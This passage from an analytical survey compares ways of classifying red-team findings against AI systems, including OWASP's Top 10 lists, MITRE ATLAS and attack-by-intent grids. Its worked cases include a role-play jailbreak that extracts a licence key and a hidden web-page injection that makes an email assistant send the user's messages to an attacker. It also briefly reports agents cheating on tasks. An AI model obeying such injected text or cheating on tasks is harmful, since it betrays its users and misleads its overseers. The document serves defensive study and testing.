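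Example B is easy to classify by objective but much harder to place on a list of hazardous content. It is nearly the same as the case Vassilev and colleagues use to illustrate "compromising connected resources", a type of privacy compromise with its own identifier, NISTAML.039. The forwarded message might only mention what time dinner is. The harm comes from who receives it, so an annotator reading only the text would see nothing wrong. AIR 2024 fits it a little better because it has categories for activities as well as for kinds of data.

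Attacks on what a model says tend to fit hazard lists, while attacks on what an application does with its access tend to fit security objectives. An email assistant tested only with AILuminate could get an excellent grade without ever being tested for B.

### Can anyone know what the attacker wants?

One objection to both kinds of label is that a prompt doesn't reveal its writer's purpose. Mazeika and colleagues discuss requests that people make for both good and bad reasons. For example, a developer may want a function that encrypts files for a security product, while a criminal may want one for ransomware. They found such requests throughout earlier test sets, and they removed or rewrote those among their own candidates so that hardly anyone would have a benign reason to make the requests that remained. This makes it easier to interpret a model's compliance as a failure, but it also removes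 many of the requests that are hardest for a model to judge.

Ghosh and colleagues instead ask annotators to judge the response, not the prompt, and to favour a benign reading of ambiguous cases. The user's purpose still matters, because their rules let a model give general information that is too indirect to act on, unless the user has shown malicious intent. The same answer can therefore be acceptable after one prompt and unacceptable after another. Stated purposes are also unreliable, as the Sapienza students showed when they presented harmful requests as research.

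Where a company deploys a model also matters. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of sexual content, which may be a desired feature in one application but unacceptable in one for children. AILuminate lets a company switch off contextual hazards like this one, but it has only two, and many other behaviours depend on the setting. Whoever labels the conversation in A needs to know the company's rules on who may have a key.

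Another difficulty is that some failures involve no attacker. Microsoft's AI red team allows for this in the scheme it uses to record its work, described in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). The scheme divides each case into the system under test, the actor the testers imitate, the steps and methods they use, the weakness that makes the failure possible, and the impact. The actor may be a scammer or an ordinary user.

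In one case, the testers posed as people in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one and someone who expressed an intention to self-harm, to see how a chatbot would respond. In another, they asked an image generator for pictures of secretaries and bosses without specifying gender, sent each prompt 50 times, and labelled the people in the images by hand. A grieving user or an office worker who wants a picture is not trying to get around safeguards. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harmful content is probably worse when it reaches such a user than when it reaches an attacker who worked to obtain it. This seems right, since the attacker expected it.

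The language of attacks is hard to avoid, though. The record of the distressed-user case still lists "defense evasion" among the tactics, although the person the testers imitated was not evading anything.

Existing schemes cover these failures unevenly. Vassilev and colleagues exclude flaws that appear without an adversary, so their taxonomy omits the distressed user. AILuminate covers that user, because its test prompts represent "malicious or vulnerable users" and its hazards include self-harm. AILuminate has no category for the gender bias, which AIR 2024 covers.

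Agents that act on their own can also behave harmfully when the user's request is harmless and nobody wanted the behaviour. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a security company's public record of safety tests, includes a benchmark for how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs in November 2026.

### Labelling the test instead of the person

Most of these objections are weaker if the label describes what the test is meant to elicit. *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)*, from the open-source language model testing tool garak, uses "intent" in this sense.

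The same idea is present in the way Mazeika and colleagues calculate the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts in which the model shows the behaviour tested for:

ASR(y, g, f) = (1/N) Σ c(f_T(x_i), y)

y is the behaviour, g is the method of attack and f is the model. The method produces N test inputs, x_1 to x_N. For each input x_i, the model writes an output f_T(x_i) of up to T tokens, and a classifier c scores it 1 if it shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The sum runs over all N inputs. The tester chooses y before any prompt exists, and the formula has no term for a person's motives.

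With this definition, the encryption function has the same label whether a developer or a criminal asks for it. The distressed-user test can get a label such as "encourages self-harm", though the imagined user has no bad aim. "Gives out a licence key" describes what the test looks for in any chatbot, and each company decides separately whether the behaviour is a failure in its own product. Garak also separates the behaviour from that decision, with a policy that records which behaviours a model permits.

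Mazeika and colleagues count an attempt as successful if the model clearly tries to do the forbidden thing, even if the code it writes is wrong, so an invented licence key would count too. Bullwinkel and colleagues likewise separate the behaviour from the harm. In their example, which is close to B, a scammer's email contains hidden instructions that make an assistant show its user a malicious link. The behaviour is the same whether the link steals data or installs malware, but the impact differs.

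The reply works less well outside planned tests. A company sorting attacks from its chat logs can't ask the senders what they were trying to elicit. It has to either guess the intent from the text or label what the model did, and when an attack fails, the response contains little to label.

Even in a planned test, a model may show a different behaviour from the one the tester was looking for. A prompt written to elicit defamation may produce hate speech about a group. Ghosh and colleagues tell annotators to decide only whether a response is unacceptable under any of the hazards, not which one. Some responses counted as failures on the defamation prompts may therefore contain no defamation.

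## What do OWASP's Top 10 and MITRE ATLAS classify?

Testers often label their findings with categories from a published catalogue so that customers and auditors will recognise them. The two best-known catalogues are OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications and MITRE ATLAS. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, ranks the risks it considers most serious for applications that use a language model. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, uses ATLAS to record what attackers do to AI systems, stage by stage. A company might use OWASP's list to decide what to fix first, and ATLAS to work out how an attack on its product would unfold.

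### The ten risks on OWASP's list

The current edition dates from 3 August 2026. OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) presents it as a guide for developers, software architects and security teams, with attack scenarios and countermeasures. It has no legal force, but Respan (2026), a company that sells red-team software, notes that auditors and large customers treat OWASP's documents as a baseline anyway. SC Media, in an article it produced with the project, gives the ten entries in this order:

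| Entry | What can go wrong | What the name refers to |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt Injection | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend | An attack method |
| LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | Private or regulated data gets out, through an answer, a log or a call to another program | A harm |
| LLM03 Excessive Agency | The model has more functions, permissions or freedom to act than its job requires | A weakness |
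| LLM04 Supply Chain | A model, dataset or add-on from a third party is unsafe or fake | A way in |
| LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning | Someone tampers with data that the model learns from or looks up | An attack method |
| LLM06 Unbounded Consumption | Uncontrolled use runs up costs, shuts out other users or lets someone copy the model | A weakness |
| LLM07 Misinformation | A person or program acts on output that is wrong but credible | A behaviour of the model |
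| LLM08 Hidden Context Exposure | Outsiders learn the system prompt or other text that users should not see | A harm |
| LLM09 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Flaws in similarity search, which picks documents for the model to read, leak or corrupt information | A weakness |
| LLM10 Improper Output Handling | Another program uses the model's output without checking it | A weakness |

The entries name different kinds of things, so one attack can fall under several. Example B, the email assistant, fits three. The hidden text on the web page is a prompt injection, the leak is a disclosure of sensitive information, and the assistant's power to send mail without asking is excessive agency. Respan gives almost the same fault as an example of excessive agency, a mail extension that can send mail when it only needs to read it.

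The right entry for example A, like its NIST objective, depends on where the chatbot got the licence key. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports a definition of prompt injection that covers input from legitimate users as well as attackers, so the role play probably counts. If the chatbot read the key from a customer database, the finding also belongs under LLM02. If the developer pasted the key into the system prompt, LLM08 fits too. OWASP advises developers to assume that outsiders can discover everything in the hidden context and to keep passwords and other secrets out of it. If the chatbot made up a plausible key that activates nothing, the user has received misinformation.

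OWASP separates some closely related entries. If a model makes a false claim and someone believes it, the problem is misinformation. If it writes code that a web browser runs without any check, the problem is improper output handling, even if the code is correct. Vector weaknesses are separate from prompt injection because attacks on similarity search can work when the retrieved documents contain no instructions. For example, when several companies share a service, one may be able to infer what another's documents contain.

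No such boundary separates the three entries for example B, so a tester who has to pick one must choose among the trick, the weakness and the damage. LLM03 is probably the most useful label for whoever repairs the assistant, because the developer can remove the assistant's permission to send mail unasked but can't stop it from encountering hostile text on the web.

### How OWASP ranks the risks

In earlier editions, a vote among practitioners set the order of OWASP's Top 10. For 2026, the project's leaders compared the vote with 7,714 incidents collected from public databases of software vulnerabilities and a database of harms involving AI. ReversingLabs, a security company that interviewed the list's founder, Steve Wilson, reports that the team built classifiers to read the records. The classifiers found enough detail to sort 6,639 of them by risk, but could not assign the other 1,075 (14%)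 to any risk.

The vote counts for three quarters of the weight and the incidents for one quarter. The leaders reasoned that the list is a product of consensus, and that one noisy year of data should not outweigh the judgment of hundreds of people who do this work. They consider a quarter enough to move an entry by a tier when the vote and the incidents differ widely.

The voters and the record broadly agreed on two of the top three entries, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, which rose to third place. In OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, calls excessive agency the risk on which expert judgement and the record agree most clearly. Zenity sells protection for AI agents and so gains from a high ranking, but Invicti, which sells tools for testing web applications, interprets the data the same way in *OWASP LLM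 Top 10 2026* (2026).

Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, objected to the ranking. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system can only repair its own faults if it has the freedom to act, so cutting that freedom could leave it less secure. This is a fair warning against responding to LLM03 by removing every permission, but the entry concerns permissions beyond what the job requires. For example, an agent that repairs software needs permission to change that software, but not access to the payroll.

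### The missing prompt injections

Practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk, but it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP's project leaders attribute the gap to a "defense effect", in which teams work hard to stop injections, so fewer clean examples reach a public database and the count understates the risk.

The explanation is plausible, but a low count could also have other causes:

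- Victims such as the user in example B may never notice.
- People may report the damage and leave out the cause. A leak that began with an injection can enter a database as a leak, and if the classifiers gave each incident a single category, it would count under LLM02.
- A vulnerability database is designed for flaws that a vendor can identify and fix. Susceptibility to injection is a general property of language models, so there may be nothing specific to report.
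- Practitioners may overrate the risk, perhaps because it is the oldest and most famous weakness of these systems.

We would expect a high vote and a low count under any of these explanations, including the defense effect, so the two figures can't show which is right. If the defense effect is real, companies' logs should show many blocked attempts, and applications with weak defenses should suffer many more successful injections than similar ones with strong defenses. Public incident counts can't test this reliably, because weakly defended companies are probably also the worst at noticing and reporting attacks. A red team could run the same attacks on an application with its defenses on and then off to measure what they prevent there, though not how often attackers try.

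Neither Invicti nor ReversingLabs reports a test of this kind, but Invicti concludes that low incident counts "mean the defenses are working". That is hard to accept as a claim about the models, because Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are learning to detect them. Both could be right if the defences work mainly by limiting the damage. For example, if an assistant obeys a hostile web page but can't send mail, the injection has succeeded, but nobody would report an incident.

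It is also unclear how far the weighting alone explains the result. Suppose that OWASP had simply averaged positions, with

S = 0.75V + 0.25R

where V is an entry's position in the vote and R its position by number of incidents, and the lowest S wins. Prompt injection, first in the vote and at best eleventh by incidents, would score at least 0.75 + 2.75 = 3.5. An entry that came second on both would score 2 and take first place. For prompt injection to stay on top, either the calculation used something finer than positions, such as vote totals in which it had a commanding lead, or someone made an allowance for the defense effect. ReversingLabs reports that the weighting determines every final position, which favours the first possibility, while Invicti calls the defense effect the main reason that the entry is still first. If Invicti is right, the position of the most prominent risk in the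 field rests partly on an untested explanation.

### Harm without an attacker

The vote and the record differed most on misinformation, which ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the record. It ended up seventh. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, from Mend.io, another security vendor, suggests that security workers underrate failures that involve no attack because they look for attackers.

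Part of the gap may come from the choice of databases. A chatbot's wrong answer would rarely appear in a vulnerability database because it isn't a software flaw, but it is exactly what a database of AI harms collects. With a different mix of the two, misinformation would probably have ranked higher or lower. The data, as OWASP's project leaders present them, measure how often failures without an attacker occur, not how much damage they do, so Mend.io goes beyond the evidence when it calls them the most expensive.

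Misinformation is worth taking seriously as a security risk because programs now act on what models write. In a hypothetical example from Invicti, a code-review assistant reports a serious flaw that doesn't exist, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it. If the assistant could also change the live system, it might try to fix something that was working.

The Top 10 is broader than a list of attacks. It covers an assistant that gives wrong answers to ordinary questions, a failure outside the NIST taxonomy, which requires an adversary. Unbounded consumption, another entry, can also happen by accident, when an agent repeats a failed step until its owner's budget runs out.

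### When the model becomes an actor

OWASP limits the LLM Top 10 to cases where the model is a component, meaning a part that an application uses, such as one that summarises reviews for a shop's website. When the model becomes an actor, with tools it can call, memory that lasts between sessions and effects on other systems, a second list applies. OWASP published the first edition of this list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, in December 2025. Its entries have the prefix ASI:

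1. Agent Goal Hijack: someone redirects what the agent is trying to achieve.
2. Tool Misuse and Exploitation: the agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way.
3. Identity and Privilege Abuse: someone exploits the accounts and permissions that the agent holds or inherits.
4. Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities: a tool, plug-in or other agent that it depends on is compromised.
5. Unexpected Code Execution: the agent runs code that its owner never approved.
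6. Memory and Context Poisoning: false or hostile material in the agent's memory affects later sessions.
7. Insecure Inter-Agent Communication: agents trust messages from one another without checking them.
8. Cascading Failures: one error spreads through connected agents.
9. Human-Agent Trust Exploitation: a person approves something harmful because the agent seems trustworthy.
10. Rogue Agents: an agent departs from its intended role and acts harmfully.

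Example B also belongs on this list, as a goal hijack and a misuse of the mail tool. These labels give some information that LLM01 doesn't. A hidden instruction that makes a shop's summariser praise a bad product is also LLM01, but the only damage in that case is a misleading summary.

The line between component and actor is less clear than the definition suggests. The component list includes excessive agency, although only a model that can act can have this problem. Its prompt injection entry covers instructions that persist in memory, which also fall under ASI06. OWASP refers readers from one list to the other and advises them to read both.

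Mend.io recommends that companies sort their AI systems by capability before choosing a list, checking whether each system can call tools, whether it keeps information between sessions, and what it can write to. An email assistant that keeps no information between sessions may still need the agentic list, because it can send messages that can't be recalled.

### How ATLAS describes an attack

MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of how intruders behave inside ordinary computer networks. ATLAS has several linked types of entry. A tactic is what the attacker is trying to achieve at one stage, a technique is a way of achieving it, and a sub-technique is a more specific version of a technique. A mitigation is a countermeasure, linked to the techniques it works against. A case study describes a whole attack as a series of techniques.

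The identifiers follow this structure. In the July 2026 release of MITRE ATLAS (2026), the tactic Reconnaissance is AML.TA0002. The technique of searching open technical databases to find out how a company uses AI is AML.T0000. Its sub-techniques add three digits to that number and cover journals, preprint repositories and company blogs.

The release has 16 tactics, which fall roughly into four stages:

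- To prepare, the attacker gathers information (Reconnaissance), acquires accounts or equipment (Resource Development), gets some kind of access to a model (AI Model Access) and tailors the attack to it (AI Attack Staging).
- To get established, the attacker enters the system (Initial Access), runs something there (Execution), stays in place (Persistence), gains higher permissions (Privilege Escalation) and avoids detection (Defense Evasion).
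- To explore, the attacker steals passwords (Credential Access), learns what else is there (Discovery), moves to other parts of the system (Lateral Movement) and gathers material (Collection).
- To finish, the attacker controls the compromised system from outside (Command and Control), carries data away (Exfiltration) or causes disruption and damage (Impact).

Fourteen of the 16 ATLAS tactics have a counterpart in ATT&CK, so a security team that already uses ATT&CK will find most of the scheme familiar. The other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, are specific to AI.

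An ATLAS tactic describes the attacker's immediate purpose, which may be unrelated to the behaviour that a test tries to elicit from the model (the test's intent). For example, setting up a website is part of an attack even before any model has read it.

Example B could look like this in ATLAS's terms:

| Tactic | What happens in example B |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | The attacker learns that a company's staff use an assistant that reads web pages |
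| Resource Development | The attacker sets up a page and hides instructions in it |
| Initial Access | An employee asks the assistant to read the page |
| Execution | The assistant follows the hidden instructions |
| Collection | It gathers the employee's messages |
| Exfiltration | It sends them to the attacker |

The ATLAS version puts the steps of the attack in order, which OWASP's three labels don't do, so the company can see several points where it could intervene. It could strip invisible text from pages before the model reads them, stop the assistant from opening the mailbox while it handles a web page, or require the employee's approval for mail to a new address. Any one of these might be enough to stop the attack.

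### Prompt injection and jailbreaks in ATLAS

ATLAS has separate techniques for prompt injection (AML.T0051) and jailbreaks (AML.T0054). The releases of late 2025 list prompt injection under the Execution tactic, with direct and indirect sub-techniques. MITRE defines Execution as running malicious code. An injection is ordinary text, so it fits that definition only by analogy, in that the model acts on the text much as a computer acts on code.

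The ATLAS entry for jailbreaks describes a prompt injection crafted to get past a model's restrictions so that the model answers freely. By that description every jailbreak is also a prompt injection, whereas Willison distinguishes the two. ATLAS listed the entry under the tactics Privilege Escalation and Defense Evasion.

Defense Evasion is also an odd category for a jailbreak. MITRE's definition concerns avoiding security software that uses AI, such as a malware detector, and a chatbot's refusal isn't quite the same kind of defense.

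ATLAS also makes only coarse distinctions between kinds of prompt. It classifies role play, appeals to sympathy and slow escalation over several turns as the same technique, AML.T0054, although Giarrusso and colleagues put them in different families. This is reasonable for a security team that only needs to know that someone got past the restrictions at a certain point, but a team training the model to resist needs to know which kinds of prompt worked, such as stories or ciphers.

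### Evidence and platforms

Since September 2025, each technique has also had a maturity level, which shows how strong the evidence for its use is. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) introduced three:

- Feasible means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated means that it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system.
- Realized means that a real attacker has used it in an incident.

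Cunningham (2026), who works at MITRE, describes a filter that lets readers select techniques by these levels. A small company could start with the realized techniques, while a government laboratory that expects well-funded attackers would want all three levels.

A technique's maturity rating reflects how good MITRE's evidence for it is, not how dangerous or difficult it is. In the July 2026 data, searching preprint repositories is demonstrated and searching journals is only feasible, although reading a preprint takes much the same skill as reading a journal article.

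A technique can also have a higher level than its sub-techniques. Acquiring public AI artifacts, such as models and datasets that anyone can download, is rated realized, but its sub-technique for datasets is rated only demonstrated. If a tester labels a finding about datasets with the broader technique instead of the sub-technique, a reader may think that attackers have already done this.

ATLAS's levels don't measure how often a technique is used. OWASP counted incidents to help decide which risks matter most, whereas one real attack is enough for ATLAS to rate a technique as realized. Further attacks don't raise its level. Prompt injection could therefore be rare in OWASP's record and still be rated realized in ATLAS.

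The platform field shows where a technique applies. Its values include Enterprise, Predictive AI, Generative AI and Agentic AI. Searching for a company's research papers is labelled Enterprise because it targets the organisation, whereas acquiring public AI artifacts has the other three labels. A team planning tests for a chatbot can use the field to drop techniques that only concern predictive systems. It should be more careful about dropping Enterprise techniques, because an attacker may well read the company's engineering blog first, although prompting the chatbot would not test for that.

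ATLAS grows quickly. It had 66 techniques and 33 case studies in September 2025. By November it had 84 techniques, 56 sub-techniques, 32 mitigations and 42 case studies, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. MITRE has since added more techniques, including "Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool" in February 2026, so the total of 84 that some websites still give is out of date.

### Case studies and the OpenClaw investigation

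The case studies in ATLAS connect its techniques to particular events. One that MITRE added for January 2026 concerns SesameOp, malware that received its commands through an OpenAI API. The attackers used the API to relay messages and hardly needed a language model. No red-team test of a model would have uncovered this, but the case belongs in ATLAS because defenders might assume that traffic to an AI company is harmless.

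MITRE investigated OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on its user's own computer, where it can read files, run commands and send messages. *MITRE Corporation*, an unsigned wiki page, dates the investigation to 9 February 2026 and credits it with seven new techniques. The page also links the investigation to the case study AML.CS0050 and to CVE-2026-25253, the public identifier of a flaw that made OpenClaw connect to whatever address a link specified and send its access token there. Someone who clicked on a hostile link could give a stranger control of the assistant and, through it, of the computer.

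The attacker exploited a fairly ordinary flaw in the software around the model and did not need to fool the model itself. The usual OWASP labels fit this flaw poorly, because it is not a prompt injection and excessive agency explains only why the consequences were so bad. In ATLAS, the theft of the token and the commands that follow are separate steps, so an investigator can record an attack in which the AI matters only at the end.

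OpenClaw also shows that ATLAS grows in response to events. Agents that install plug-ins and act through their owners' accounts opened new methods to attackers, and MITRE catalogued some of them within weeks. But a team testing a new kind of product can't rely on ATLAS to anticipate attacks that nobody has tried or published.

### Choosing between them

OWASP's list is the better starting point for deciding what to work on. It is short enough for a manager to read, ranks its entries by priority, and covers accidents as well as attacks. Respan recommends naming the application feature that makes each of the ten entries possible. For example, an email assistant that never uses similarity search has no obvious exposure to LLM09. If no feature matches an entry, either the risk doesn't apply or the team has overlooked part of its system.

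Respan also advises sorting the entries by the access each test requires. A tester can try prompt injection through the chat window, but checking for supply chain problems or poisoned data means inspecting where the model and its data came from. A report based only on chat tests would therefore be misleading if it showed a pass on all ten entries, and should mark the ones it did not cover as untested.

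OWASP's ranking is a poor guide to the risks of any particular application, because it reflects the opinions of practitioners across the industry and incidents across many products. Improper output handling ranks tenth, but it could be the most serious problem for a tool that writes code and runs it immediately.

ATLAS suits threat modelling, in which a team works out who might attack a system, what they would want and how they could get it. The team can start from something worth protecting, such as the mailbox in example B, and work backwards through the tactics to find the routes to it. ATLAS doesn't rank the techniques, so the team has to decide which routes are likely. It is also too long for a small company to use as a checklist, and it describes mitigations too briefly for an engineer to build them.

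OWASP's list and ATLAS classify invented facts differently. When a coding assistant recommends a software package that doesn't exist, OWASP's list treats the false statement as the risk, whether or not anyone exploits it. ATLAS has a technique called "Publish Hallucinated Entities", in which an attacker notices the invented name, creates a malicious package with that name and waits for people to install it. A tester using OWASP's list would measure how often the assistant invents packages. A tester using ATLAS would also check whether an outsider could predict the names and register them.

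### Harmful content falls outside both

Neither catalogue has categories for most of the harmful content that companies test for. Infosecurity Magazine's account of OWASP's list mentions bias and other harmful content only as possible effects of prompt injection. ATLAS has broad entries for harm to users and to society under Impact, but unlike AILuminate's categories, these do not separate advice on self-harm from hate speech or defamation.

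The gap is largest when the user makes a harmful request directly. If a user asks a chatbot for instructions to make a weapon and it supplies them, the exchange involves no injection, excessive permissions or leak. If the instructions are accurate, they aren't misinformation either. If the user had needed role play to get them, the finding would go under LLM01 (prompt injection). A model that refuses nothing could therefore look better on OWASP's list than one whose refusals sometimes fail.

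Microsoft's tests with distressed users and with pictures of bosses and secretaries have no clear place in the catalogues either. A company that runs such tests needs a list of hazards as well as the catalogues. If it also tests for attacks, it needs a way to record both an attack and a hazard for the same conversation.

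## What is gained by crossing technique with intent?

A tester who has a list of techniques and a list of intents can make a grid with techniques as columns and intents as rows. Each cell then holds the tests that use one technique in pursuit of one intent. Example A, in which a user coaxes a licence key out of a chatbot, belongs where the column for role play meets the row for giving away keys. The grid might show that role play fails to get keys but succeeds in getting bad medical advice, or that nobody has tried a cipher for either. A tester who sorted by only one of the lists would miss both facts.

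### Searching for attacks cell by cell

Early programs that searched for attacks often found one trick that worked and then produced variations on it. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, used a grid to avoid this. One side had ten risk categories, such as self-harm and fraud, and the other had ten attack styles, such as role play and misspellings. Each of the 100 cells could hold one prompt. To fill them, a program repeated four steps:

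1. It picked a prompt from the grid and a different cell to write for, favouring cells whose current prompts worked badly.
2. A language model rewrote the prompt twice, once to fit the new risk category and once to fit the new style.
3. The program discarded the result if it was too similar to the original.
4. The model under attack answered the new prompt, and another language model compared the answer with the one that the cell's current prompt had produced. The prompt that drew the more unsafe answer kept the cell.

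After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the grid drew unsafe answers from small Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, and 98% drew them from Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. All four models are long out of date. Because each cell keeps only its best prompt, these figures are closer to the share of combinations for which the program found a working attack, and they aren't comparable with the 13.6% at Sapienza.

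Moving prompts between cells helped the search. The program did worse when it could only improve each prompt within its own cell, and when it had to write every prompt from scratch. An attack that works for one risk often needs only small changes to work for another, so a successful attack in one cell is worth trying in neighbouring cells.

A full grid may still hold few distinct attacks. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the similarity check, the success rate rose to 99%, but the program reused its best prompts in many cells. The program also labelled each prompt by the instruction given to the rewriting model, and no step checked that a prompt in the misspellings column contained misspellings.

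The researchers also trained Llama 2 on the prompts they had found. The success rate of similar prompts held back from training fell from 92% to 0.3%, but a new search against the retrained model reached 39%, so the training protected less well against new attacks. *RainbowPlus* (2025) later let each cell keep several prompts instead of only the most successful one.

### What a cell can show

Test reports can use the same layout. Strands Agents' *Reading the report*, part of the documentation for a toolkit for building AI agents, gives an invented example with three test cases and two attack strategies. Crescendo escalates slowly over a conversation, while GOAT has an attacking language model choose its techniques as it goes. GOAT succeeds in all three cases and Crescendo in one. A summary by strategy would show that GOAT is stronger, and a summary by risk would show that three of the four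 attacks on sensitive data worked. The grid also shows that Crescendo fails on one of the sensitive-data cases where GOAT succeeds, so a team that ran only Crescendo would have thought that case was safe.

The ranking of models by resistance can change with the attacker's intent. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) tested injections that steer a model towards an incorrect result or a harmful one. On language tasks, Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant to attacks aimed at incorrect results, which succeeded 9.6% of the time. Claude Opus 5 was the most resistant to attacks aimed at harmful results, which succeeded 4.1% of the time, but attacks aimed at incorrect results succeeded against it 19.2% of the time. If a tester averaged results across both kinds of attack, the model that ranked first could depend on how many tests of each kind the benchmark contained.

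### A grid for the research literature

Iyer and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks used a grid to find which kinds of attack public benchmarks omit. They started with 932 papers, published from early 2023 to April 2026, from a database kept by Promptfoo, a company that makes red-team software. They then had Gemini 3.1 Pro list every named attack that works on a model already in use, which excluded tampering with training data. This gave 6,366 mentions in 863 of the papers.

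The researchers then merged different names for the same attack, partly by using more than 50 hand-compiled groups of aliases, and ended up with 2,521 attack groups. GCG, the program that builds nonsense strings, has 29 names, and 376 of the papers mention it. AutoDAN has 11 names in 259 papers.

Next they sorted the groups into a taxonomy with 507 narrowest categories, or leaves. The attacks from the papers fell into 401 of them. The researchers wrote the other 106 from the wider security literature and their own reasoning, as placeholders for attacks such as an injection in a calendar invitation. Leaves vary greatly in breadth, and one for altered images holds 126 attacks.

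They also placed every leaf in a grid of four targets by six techniques. The targets come from STRIDE, a method for listing the ways someone might attack a piece of software. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* explains its six categories: spoofing (false claims of identity), tampering (unauthorised changes to data), repudiation (denying what one has done), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining powers one shouldn't have). Iyer and colleagues adapted four of them:

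- Safety and alignment bypass, from tampering: the model produces output that its rules forbid.
- System and tool hijacking, from elevation of privilege: the model takes an action that the attacker has no right to order.
- Information exfiltration, from information disclosure: the attacker obtains data that should stay private.
- Service disruption, from denial of service: the system becomes slow, expensive or useless.

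The grid omits spoofing and repudiation, which were judged irrelevant to attacks on a model in use. An attacker who poses as an administrator is spoofing, but the grid classes the pose as a technique, not a target. Safety bypass fits tampering only loosely, since a chatbot that writes a scam letter hasn't changed anyone's data.

Each technique column is named after a way of getting past a particular defence:

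- Instructional attacks defeat the ranking that puts the developer's instructions above the user's.
- Persuasion and deception defeat safety training.
- Obfuscation defeats filters that read the input.
- Cross-modal attacks use images or sound to avoid safety measures built for text.
- Indirect injection defeats the separation between instructions and outside data.
- Attacks on model internals exploit the way the model computes its output, for instance by altering its internal signals while it runs.

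The grid contains this many leaves:

| Target | Instructional | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Cross-modal | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and alignment bypass | 78 | 108 | 125 | 53 | 0 | 13 |
| System and tool hijacking | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 | 0 |
| Information exfiltration | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Service disruption | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

The top row has 377 of the 507 leaves, or 74%. It also combines every kind of forbidden content, including all seven of HarmBench's categories of harmful behaviour. A team that wants to distinguish hate speech from weapons advice would need rows more like those of Samvelyan and colleagues.

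### Output, action and the case of GCG

The top two rows differ in what the model has to do for the attack to succeed. The target is safety bypass if the model only has to write something harmful, such as the source code of a virus, and system hijacking if it has to act, by running that code or calling a tool. The distinction is useful because a company can filter text but needs access controls to limit actions.

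The taxonomy sorts attacks by their role in research and puts GCG under attack generation, because researchers treat it as a way of discovering attacks. The grid sorts attacks by what happens when someone sends the resulting string to a model. It puts GCG under safety bypass by obfuscation, because the string makes the model produce forbidden text and Iyer and colleagues judge that it does so by getting past input filters. This avoids confusing the search with the prompt it produces, but the choice of column is debatable, because the string also has to overcome the model's safety training.

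Example A belongs in the persuasion column because it uses role play. Its row, like its NIST objective, depends on where the key comes from. The row is safety bypass if the model makes up a key and information exfiltration if it reads a real one.

Example B, the email assistant that obeys a web page, is plainly an indirect injection, but its row is less clear. It could be hijacking, because the assistant has to take an action by sending mail, or exfiltration, because the attacker wants private messages. The grid has 45 leaves for hijacking by indirect injection and none for exfiltration, so the researchers apparently put thefts like B under hijacking.

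### Which cells the benchmarks test

Iyer and colleagues then placed three benchmarks in the grid by reading their documentation. One was HarmBench, which Mazeika and colleagues first used to compare 18 methods of attack. The other two test agents. *InjecAgent* (2024) covers injections that cause direct harm, such as an unauthorised money transfer, and injections that steal personal data. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates an office, a bank, a travel agency and a Slack workspace, and gives an agent ordinary tasks in each while the data contains hostile text. It has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, and pairing those from the same setting gives 629 test cases.

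HarmBench covers four cells, all in the top row. It tests obfuscation and persuasion thoroughly but uses only a few methods for instructional and cross-modal attacks. InjecAgent and AgentDojo both cover indirect injection for hijacking and for exfiltration. Together, the three benchmarks cover at most 6 of the 24 cells, or 4 without the two that HarmBench covers only partially. AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, which also test for harmful output, add no new cells.

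HarmBench shares no cells with the two agent benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, but those two occupy the same two cells. Iyer and colleagues' claim that the three main benchmarks have no overlapping cells is therefore only partly true. Even so, a model's HarmBench score does not measure how it handles a hostile web page.

None of the six benchmarks has a test suite for service disruption, although published attacks can be severe. The OverThink attack, for example, made reasoning models generate up to 46 times as many tokens while still answering correctly. A benchmark that scores only the answers would record no failure, so filling this row requires new measurements as well as new prompts. Iyer and colleagues propose recording tokens, delay, cost and whether the answer is correct.

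Some tests do cover disruption, though. Debenedetti and colleagues measure how often an agent still completes the user's task under attack, which they say can be read as a form of robustness to denial of service. Most of the models they tested lost 10 to 25 percentage points on this measure. It would detect an agent that abandons its work but not one that finishes at 46 times the price.

Two benchmarks outside the audit go further. *BenchOverflow* (2026), which Iyer and colleagues cite only as a source of attacks, has more than 300 prompts for each of nine ways of provoking excessively long output. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) crosses two attack routes, direct and indirect, with six attacker objectives, including denial of service. In its denial-of-service test, the attacker uses an entry in a chatbot's memory to try to make the chatbot talk only about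 Winnie-the-Pooh.

Their design also shows that a benchmark can include every category on both axes and still miss some combinations. Their ten simulated applications include both routes and all six objectives but cover only seven of the twelve combinations. Direct denial-of-service attacks, for example, are missing.

### How the mix of attacks has changed

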